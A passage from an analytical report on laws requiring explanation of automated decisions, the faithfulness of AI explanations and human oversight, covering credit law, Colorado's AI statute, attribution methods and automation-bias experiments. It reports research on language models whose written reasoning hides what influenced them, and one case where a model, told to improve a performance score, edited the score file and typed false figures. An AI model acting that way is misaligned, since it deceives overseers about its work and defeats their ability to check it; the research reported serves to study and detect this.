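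The applicant with a missed payment and a new job might receive a notice listing "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of employment". Both reasons are true, and she could discover from the first if the lender had confused her with her sister. But she would not learn that the lender refuses only people who have both problems, or that she needs to wait just a few months before applying again.

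The duty also requires lenders only to explain their reasons, not to justify them. If a lender marks applicants down for the age of the car they want to buy, it has to tell them so, even if they can't see what the car's age has to do with repaying the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, confirmed in a press release that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Under the circular, a lender also cannot defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model.

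For refusals of credit, that is nearly the same as the explanation condition. Unlike Muller's version, it also covers a loan officer who follows a model's advice and doesn't require anyone to explain why a model granted a loan.

In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) stated that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms when none of those reasons accurately describes the basis for their decision. For example, a model might lower an applicant's score because of the shops where she uses her card. If the lender ticks "Income insufficient" because it is the nearest item on the list, she may waste months trying to earn more.

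Neither circular is still in effect. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among those withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the law firm WBK reports that the agency withdrew multiple items on notices for refusals based on AI. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents, a large part of what the agency had issued since 2011. Because the agency withdrew so many documents at once, the withdrawal is weak evidence that it thought the circular had misread the law.

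The statute and the regulation are still in force, and the duty to give reasons never depended on the circular. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) also warns companies that other regulators, courts and plaintiffs may have adopted some of the withdrawn positions. Refused applicants can sue under the Act themselves.

Lenders no longer have a clear official statement that they may not use a model they cannot explain. But that conclusion still seems hard to avoid, because Regulation B has no exception for complex models, and a lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a refusal cannot send a lawful notice. A lender would have a more promising argument if it worked out its reasons with a second program that only approximates the model, and claimed that the result was accurate enough.

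### Colorado's new law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026. The new law replaces general regulation of "high-risk" systems with duties on companies that apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance.

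Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Unlike California, Colorado has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. If a loan officer considers a score but decides for herself, the law still covers her decision if the score affected it.

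It can be hard to establish whether the score influenced the officer's decision, because nobody knows for certain what the officer would have decided without it. Draft rules published in October included a presumption about when influence is material. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and wanted it narrowed to the statute's wording.

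After a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to give them a plain-language description of the decision and the role the system played. They can also ask which system it was, who developed it, what categories of personal data it used, and where that data came from. The statute does not expressly require the company to tell them why the system produced its output. The first draft of the rules would have required the company to give the principal reasons too, according to National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026), though the state revised that draft before adopting the final rules.

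Loan applicants in Colorado can learn more about why they were refused than job applicants can. A lender can use the federal credit notice to meet its Colorado duty only if the notice also includes what Colorado requires. A refused applicant would then learn the principal reasons under federal law and the role of the score under state law. A rejected job applicant might learn only that a program ranked her.

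The law sets stricter requirements for the person who reviews a decision. An applicant can request "meaningful human review", in which a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, and "the principal factors used to generate the output".

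California does not require this last kind of knowledge, which would help a loan officer judge whether a bank's letter about a missed payment recorded in error undermines the score. Colorado gives the explanation first to the reviewer, as Robbins recommended. The applicant can have the missed payment corrected in her data, but the statute does not entitle her to have the score itself corrected.

The consumer can demand the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors in the final rules, which the state adopted on 19 November: potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility, and whether qualified staff are available. This could reward opacity, because if nobody can identify the principal factors behind a score, the company may argue that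 a review meeting the definition is not feasible. But a company that refuses a review has to support its position with specific evidence, and the attorney general may well reject an argument based on a difficulty that the company created by choosing an opaque model.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and had already announced an initial focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague for businesses to plan around. The state also holds that the law does not bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that reading, a family whose welfare claim is refused by a public office's algorithm would have to look for protection elsewhere.

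### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026). Its strictest duties for individual decisions concern "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan assessments and hiring. Under the duties listed in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators must provide a "meaningful explanation" of the system's outcomes and of the main criteria and principles behind them, and a summary of the training data. They must also set up a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, and document their safety measures.

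A Korean lender's explanation would have to cover more than Colorado's statute requires, because it must include the criteria as well as the system's role. But the Korean Act requires the explanation only as far as it is technically feasible, so a lender with an opaque network can presumably describe the kinds of data it uses and admit that it cannot say more about the individual case. The EESC's 2019 exception allowed much the same.

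Companies face little immediate pressure to test the scope of the exception. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the government rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily suspend fines.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not companies. It applies when a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone. The department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have brief, easily reversed effects, such as a short delay in issuing a minor permit. Level IV decisions have lasting, irreversible effects, as might happen if a refugee were sent back to a country where she faces persecution.

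The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must also give people a meaningful explanation, with more detail at higher levels. At level I, a general description of common results can be enough. At levels III and IV, the department must send an explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service.

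Since a revision in 2023, that explanation has had to cover the system's role, the data, the criteria it applied and the output. It must also include a justification of the decision and the principal factors that led to it. None of the other rules on automated decisions discussed so far expressly requires both an explanation of the system and a justification of the result. If a department used the lender's formula to decide on hardship grants, it would have to explain the score of 70 and then give grounds for refusing a grant to someone in that position.

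This is very close to both halves of Muller's statement. The directive even applies the duty to explain to high-risk decisions, which Muller, as reported, did not. It also specifies how high the risk must be, though the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and has an interest in a low score. An inexplicable system would be hard to use at the higher levels, even just for advice, because the department could not describe the criteria the system had applied. At level I, the department might only ever have to give a general description.

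### Two international treaties

The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, announced that the EU had ratified its Framework Convention on AI on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications (signatures do not count), at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force.

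The treaty requires governments to ensure adequate transparency and oversight for AI systems, suited to the context and the risks. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that it made or substantially informed. That would include many decisions a person signs, since a system's score can substantially inform a loan officer's decision. But governments choose how to carry this out, and they could reasonably disagree about whether a list of reasons is enough to contest a refusal. The treaty does not itself prohibit systems that nobody can explain.

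The International Labour Organization's treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, is more specific. The organisation adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among those against, and the UK among those abstaining. According to the law firm Garrigues, the treaty enters into force 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027.

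Before workers start, platforms will have to tell them about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. When such a system makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work or working arrangements, she can request a written explanation. If the platform withholds her pay, suspends her account or ends her engagement, she can also ask for a review "as appropriate". When giving effect to both rights, governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement".

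What counts as appropriate involvement is debatable. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a review must be meaningful and carried out by a person who can assess the decision, listen to the worker, examine the facts and reverse the result. A platform could not meet this standard by merely running the same system again on the same data. The draft Colorado rules similarly barred a system from taking part in the review of its own decision.

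De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, and a platform's lawyers would stress the flexible words "appropriate" and "as appropriate". The negotiating record will do little to resolve such disagreements, because employers and workers negotiated this article behind closed doors. Courts will have to rely mainly on the text. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* describes the provisions on automated management as very heavily contested. The delegates also ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation that was supposed to accompany the treaty with more detailed guidance.

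De Stefano wants workers to learn the main reasons for a decision and the factors that materially influenced it. A driver who suddenly gets fewer trips should find out whether the cause was her cancellations, her ratings or suspected fraud. He also writes that a system too opaque to explain is "impossible to control, audit, or correct". This resembles Muller's link between explanation and command, but it goes too far. A platform can discover from the results that a system suspends migrant drivers twice as often as others, and stop using it, without knowing how the system works internally. His claim is more convincing for the individual driver, who can hardly correct a mistake that nobody can identify.

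The treaty covers decisions that an automated system "generates", and platforms may argue that this excludes decisions a manager makes on a system's advice. The EU's Platform Work Directive expressly includes decisions made on a system's advice.

The treaty also leaves out everyone who does not work through a platform. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* (2026) cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers surveyed worked in firms that used at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries. The article suggests using the treaty as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces, where it has no legal force.

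### Checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations require human approval at chosen checkpoints, particularly before actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, rather than for everything an agent does. It also recommends checking regularly that this oversight still works.

With a checkpoint, the agent that cancelled a needed software contract after 400 steps would have had to stop for approval before the cancellation. Its user would then have had to judge one action instead of 400. But the agent had already mistaken a renewal date for an expiry date at step 37. If the request read "Cancel contract expiring on 31 March?", she might well approve it unless she opened the contract herself. Checkpoints are practical because the user does not have to review every step, but this also means she can miss an earlier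 mistake.

The OECD's AI Principles of 2019, updated in 2024, call for plain information, where feasible and useful, about the factors and logic behind an output, so that people can understand and challenge the output. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI states that responsibility must always rest with a person or an existing legal entity, and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions over to AI.

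The table compares the more detailed instruments.

| Instrument | Binding? | Human involvement required | Explanation owed | To whom | May an inexplicable system be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | Yes, from January 2027 | None as such, but enough of it takes a decision outside the rules | Logic, inputs and outputs of automated decisions | The person affected, on request | Yes, if a person is sufficiently involved; otherwise the business must still describe its logic |
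| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes | Human intervention on request, if the decision was solely automated | Information about the decision | The person affected | Not expressly prohibited, but the person must be able to contest the decision |
| US credit law | Yes | None | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Not if the lender cannot identify those reasons |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, from January 2027, with enforcement restricted by a court | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | The system's role; the principal factors | The role to the person affected, the factors to the reviewer | Yes, though a proper review would be difficult |
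| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines suspended for now | Intervention and supervision for high-impact AI | Outcomes, main criteria, summary of training data | Mainly the people affected | Yes, because the duty extends only to what is feasible |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal departments | A human takes the final decision at levels III and IV | The system's role, data, criteria and output, with a justification | The person affected | Hardly, at the higher levels |
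| Council of Europe convention | Only once in force, for states that ratify | Adequate oversight | Enough information to contest a decision | The person affected | Left to national law |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Not before June 2027, for states that ratify | "Appropriate" involvement | Written explanation of significant harmful decisions | The worker, on request | Not expressly prohibited, but the platform must still explain such decisions |
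| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Approval at selected checkpoints | No legal duty | Nobody in particular | Yes |

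## Whether explanations of AI systems are true to how they work

American credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and the CJEU requires an account of the principles "actually applied". Both duties assume that somebody can find out what those reasons or principles were. This is quick to do for a short formula, but even the researchers who built a large language model may be unable to do it.

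### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid much of the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, which developers restrict to forms that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a table of points that a person can add up.

One of her models predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person.

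Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model mainly because the simpler model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

Rudin also points out that people using a readable model can see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this may fail to allow for it. Mistakes in the data are also easier to find in a readable model. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. She reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

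Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as others, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of debts. She calls the usual objection, that they must be less accurate, a myth. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

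Rudin's comparison with COMPAS does not show that three rules can match a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. She does cite other studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning, but much of her evidence comes from her own projects, and all of it dates from 2018 or earlier. For images, she acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains, though she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. A short list of rules cannot draft letters as a language model can.

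Developers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. Rudin describes an algorithm that looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. With 10,000 past loans, it would leave out a rule that corrected only 80 mistakes. Finding the best short list of rules takes a lot of computation and some knowledge of the field, and a company can hardly charge much for three rules once it has published them.

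Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes a milder rule, which would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones would be. This rule seems modest, and it would provide the evidence that is missing for most industries.

A rule can be easy to read and still be bad. For example, a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences can see exactly why the Florida rules predict his arrest, but he may well object to a court counting his age and sex against him.

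### Dividing the score between the factors

If the model is opaque, a lender can use an attribution method, which assigns each input a share of the result. One well-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's joint earnings among its members.

The loan formula, risk = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB, shows how this works. A is a missed payment and B is a job held for under a year. The calculation needs a baseline, here a person with neither problem, who scores 10. The refused applicant has both problems and scores 70, so there are 60 points to divide between them. The calculation adds the problems to the baseline one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the points each one adds.

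| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

The attribution ranks the missed payment above the new job, but the counterfactual explanation does not rank them, because removing either problem brings the applicant's score below 50 and gets her the loan. If she saw only the figures 35 and 25, she might think the new job mattered little and not wait until she had held it for a year.

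Both explanations are correct, and neither justifies the rule.

The Shapley values also don't show the 30 points that the formula adds for the combination, because the method gives half of them to each factor. A second lender with the rule risk = 10 + 35A + 25B would send the applicant the same score and the same two values. With a cut-off of 50, the two lenders refuse the same people. But if both lowered it to 40, only the second lender would also refuse people who had only missed a payment, because its rule gives them a score of 45.

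The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who scores 30 and has also missed a payment, but has held the same job for years. The missed payment now gets no points, and the new job gets all 40. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where an input can be relevant under one baseline and irrelevant under another. A lender that preferred not to discuss a factor could choose a baseline that gives it no points.

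As this freedom would suggest, the methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often gave different explanations. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into the problem at work, and they had no principled way to decide which method to believe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the factors in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

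Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Adding each problem separately to a clean record gives A 20 points and B 10. Removing each separately from the refused applicant's record gives A 50 and B 40. Both calculations describe the formula correctly, as do the Shapley values, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share a baseline and measure the same quantity. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties. So a law that requires "the main factors" leaves a lender some choice about what to report.

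Approximating an opaque model with a simpler one is riskier, because the simpler model may use different facts. Rudin's example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. It approximated the program with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may use no information about race beyond facts that are correlated with it, such as criminal history. The formula could then predict the scores well and still be wrong about what produced them. (This would not make COMPAS fair, since the correlated facts could still put black defendants at a disadvantage.)

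For images, attribution produces heat maps like the ones available for Robbins's program that sorts photographs of moles. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a picture of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

### Changing the input and running the model again

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check because the lender can run the model again with one fact changed. If the result changes, the explanation is true of the model, even if the model is opaque. The explanation may leave out other changes that would have altered the result, and the lender chooses which ones to mention.

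Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this method to language models, whose input is text. In one case they asked Gemma, a Google model, to explain a short program. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the wrong range for the numbers that one part of the program could produce. The program called two quantities "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused it.

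An employer could test a hiring program in the same way, by running April's application 30 times with her own name and 30 times with another. The test needs many runs because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues used 5 to 15 changes and cost about one or two dollars in total, so cost is not a major obstacle to investigating a complaint.

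The hard part is thinking of the right change to test. Karvonen and colleagues trust their measurements of what each change did, but expect many of the explanations based on them to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They also excluded behaviour that shifts with any small rewording, such as whether the heroine of a story is called Sarah or Anna. If a rejection were that unstable, there might be no main factor to report, and the employer would have good reason not to use the program.

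### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps seem to be what Muller asked for, and many researchers treat them as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers involving chains of thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, the central claims relied on the written steps to show how the model worked.

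Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for faithful reasoning. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the text must disclose every important cause, though not every internal calculation. The steps should also be logically sound, but they apply this criterion less strictly because a model can accurately describe its own bad reasoning.

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be incomplete. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from them. Similarly, a model that assesses loans might give a good description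 of how loan officers think without explaining how it reached its own decision.

To measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

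Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and the size of the model made little difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

- When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, the reasoning acknowledged it 79.4% of the time.
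- When it cited the opinion of a Stanford professor, the rate was 53.9%.
- When it told the model that it had given the same answer before, the rate was 35.5%.

The last two should worry a lender because a loan file may well contain a manager's opinion or a note of an earlier refusal. Either could influence the result without appearing in the reasons given.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so none of them is a fixed property of a model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted acknowledgements more generously, and that the model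 may have changed in the meantime. Classifying his data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The tests may also understate how faithful written reasoning is on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it could hardly manage a company's contracts that way. An agent's notes over 400 steps may therefore be more reliable than its explanation of a single answer.

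But unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions, though less often in models trained to reason. One sign is a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer. Barez and colleagues describe another, in which a model miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. The final answer is right, but it cannot have come from the steps as written.

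Even when a model's reasoning is faithful, the person who needs it may not see it. Young searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. A loan officer who sees only the final answer could miss a factor that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

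Newer models are not necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely, on average, to use that word now or later. They can then use the model's internal state at any point to list the words the model is most disposed to use, whether or not it writes them.

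In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered 8. The model never wrote "spider", but the word appeared in the internal list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This result is better evidence than a written chain of thought because it shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

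In a larger test of the method, Gurnee and colleagues had the model silently choose something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the internal representation of each concept into the part that their method reads and the rest. The readable part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

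When the researchers completely suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. The method can also reveal misconduct. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to improve a system's performance score, it instead edited the file containing the score, and the word "manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false figures.

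The method does not explain every decision. It produces a list of separate words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how the words relate to each other. If a model assessing a loan had "payment", "job" and "refuse" on its list, an officer could not tell whether the job counted for or against the applicant, or whether only the combination led to the refusal. The method also has trouble with concepts that have no one-word name, and some of the lists make no sense to the researchers.

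Some processing bypasses these patterns. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language for a passage but still continued it in good Spanish. A model that had assessed many loan files might also come to rate them automatically. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their method can detect every harmful plan. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although a Google DeepMind researcher has reproduced some findings on another model. The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

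Karvonen and colleagues tested three other tools that turn internal activity into words or lists of features. They asked an AI model to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool stated the link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

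The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the tools alter the model's internal state, whereas Gurnee and colleagues did alter it with their swaps. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's reasons for an ordinary decision directly from its internal activity.

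They also trained models to predict their own behaviour, with some success. But a different model trained on the same information predicted that behaviour equally well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. A lender that asks a model why it refused someone should probably treat the reply as an informed outsider's opinion and check it by changing the input.

### Which systems can meet the explanation condition

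The weak version of Muller's condition requires an account of what a model generally responds to. The middle version requires an account of the main factors in a particular case, and the strong version requires an account of every factor that could have changed the result, with a justification in advance. The table shows what seems possible at present.

| Kind of system | Weak version | Middle version | Strong version |
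|---|---|---|---|
| Short model that people can read | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the official can also defend the rule |
| Opaque model using meaningful facts, such as credit data | Yes, after testing on many cases | Often, if the organisation checks the factors by rerunning the model | No |
| Opaque image classifier | Doubtful | Rarely | No |
| Language model | Partly | Sometimes, after experiments on the particular result | No |
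| AI agent on a long task | Partly | Sometimes, after an investigation | No |

Suppose the opaque credit model uses 30 yes-or-no facts. The lender can change each fact separately and then each pair together, which takes 30 + 435 = 465 runs. These runs would reveal a combined effect like the one between the missed payment and the new job, and let the lender write an accurate letter about it. They could miss an effect that needs three facts, so the strong version still can't be achieved.

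A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list every change to the input that might have altered the output. A company may still be able to establish by experiment that a certain sentence in a file led to a refusal, which is enough for the middle version if that sentence was the main factor. If the experiments find nothing, the company has only the model's own account, and the hint tests show why it should not present that account as the reason.

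For loans, the choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of explanation method. If Rudin is right that readable models lose little accuracy on this kind of data, a lender that uses an opaque model makes its refusals harder to explain and gains little accuracy. A lender that believes the gain is larger can test both kinds of model on its past loans and publish the difference in accuracy.

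## Whether people given oversight can exercise it

A faithful explanation helps a refused applicant only if someone uses it to find a mistake and corrects the result. Laws on human oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, are based on the assumption that a competent person with the right information and enough authority will do this. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly with systems that advise a person, and found that people leave many errors uncorrected.

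### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, while the others could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore it. On randomly chosen puzzles, the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer, confidently and with a short rationale.

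People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and overrode 7.3% of its correct ones. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

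Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often this happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway, so some participants may have thought about the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer. The fall in accuracy compared with people working alone is better evidence of harm.

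| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half of them received 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. But they still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot.

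In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but even people with no time limit followed 74.6% of the wrong answers they received.

None of these people had the job of checking the chatbot or any training in how to do it. A loan officer who is responsible for the result might be more careful than they were, but she might be less careful if the last 50 scores she checked were all correct.

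### When checking makes the results worse

An overseer can also replace correct results with wrong ones. If a model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a loan officer overrides it at the rates from the first experiment, she corrects about 20 of its 100 mistakes but reverses about 66 of its 900 correct results. The lender ends up with about 854 correct decisions instead of 900. At the rates people reached with rewards and feedback, she would correct 42 mistakes and introduce 70 new ones.

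Her review increases the number of correct decisions only if

share of wrong results × how often she overrides them > share of correct results × how often she overrides those.

With the first set of rates, the model would have to be wrong more than about 27% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because a working credit model should make fewer errors than the chatbot did, and officers may behave differently when errors are rare. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas a lender might accept several bad loans to avoid one unjust refusal.

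*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

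The benefit of combining people with an AI depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at telling when the AI is wrong. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations are most likely to buy a system for tasks it does better than their staff.

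Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, which is only part of an overseer's job. An officer who never improves on any of the program's scores may still be useful if she stops the program when it starts refusing everyone.

### Professionals and discrimination

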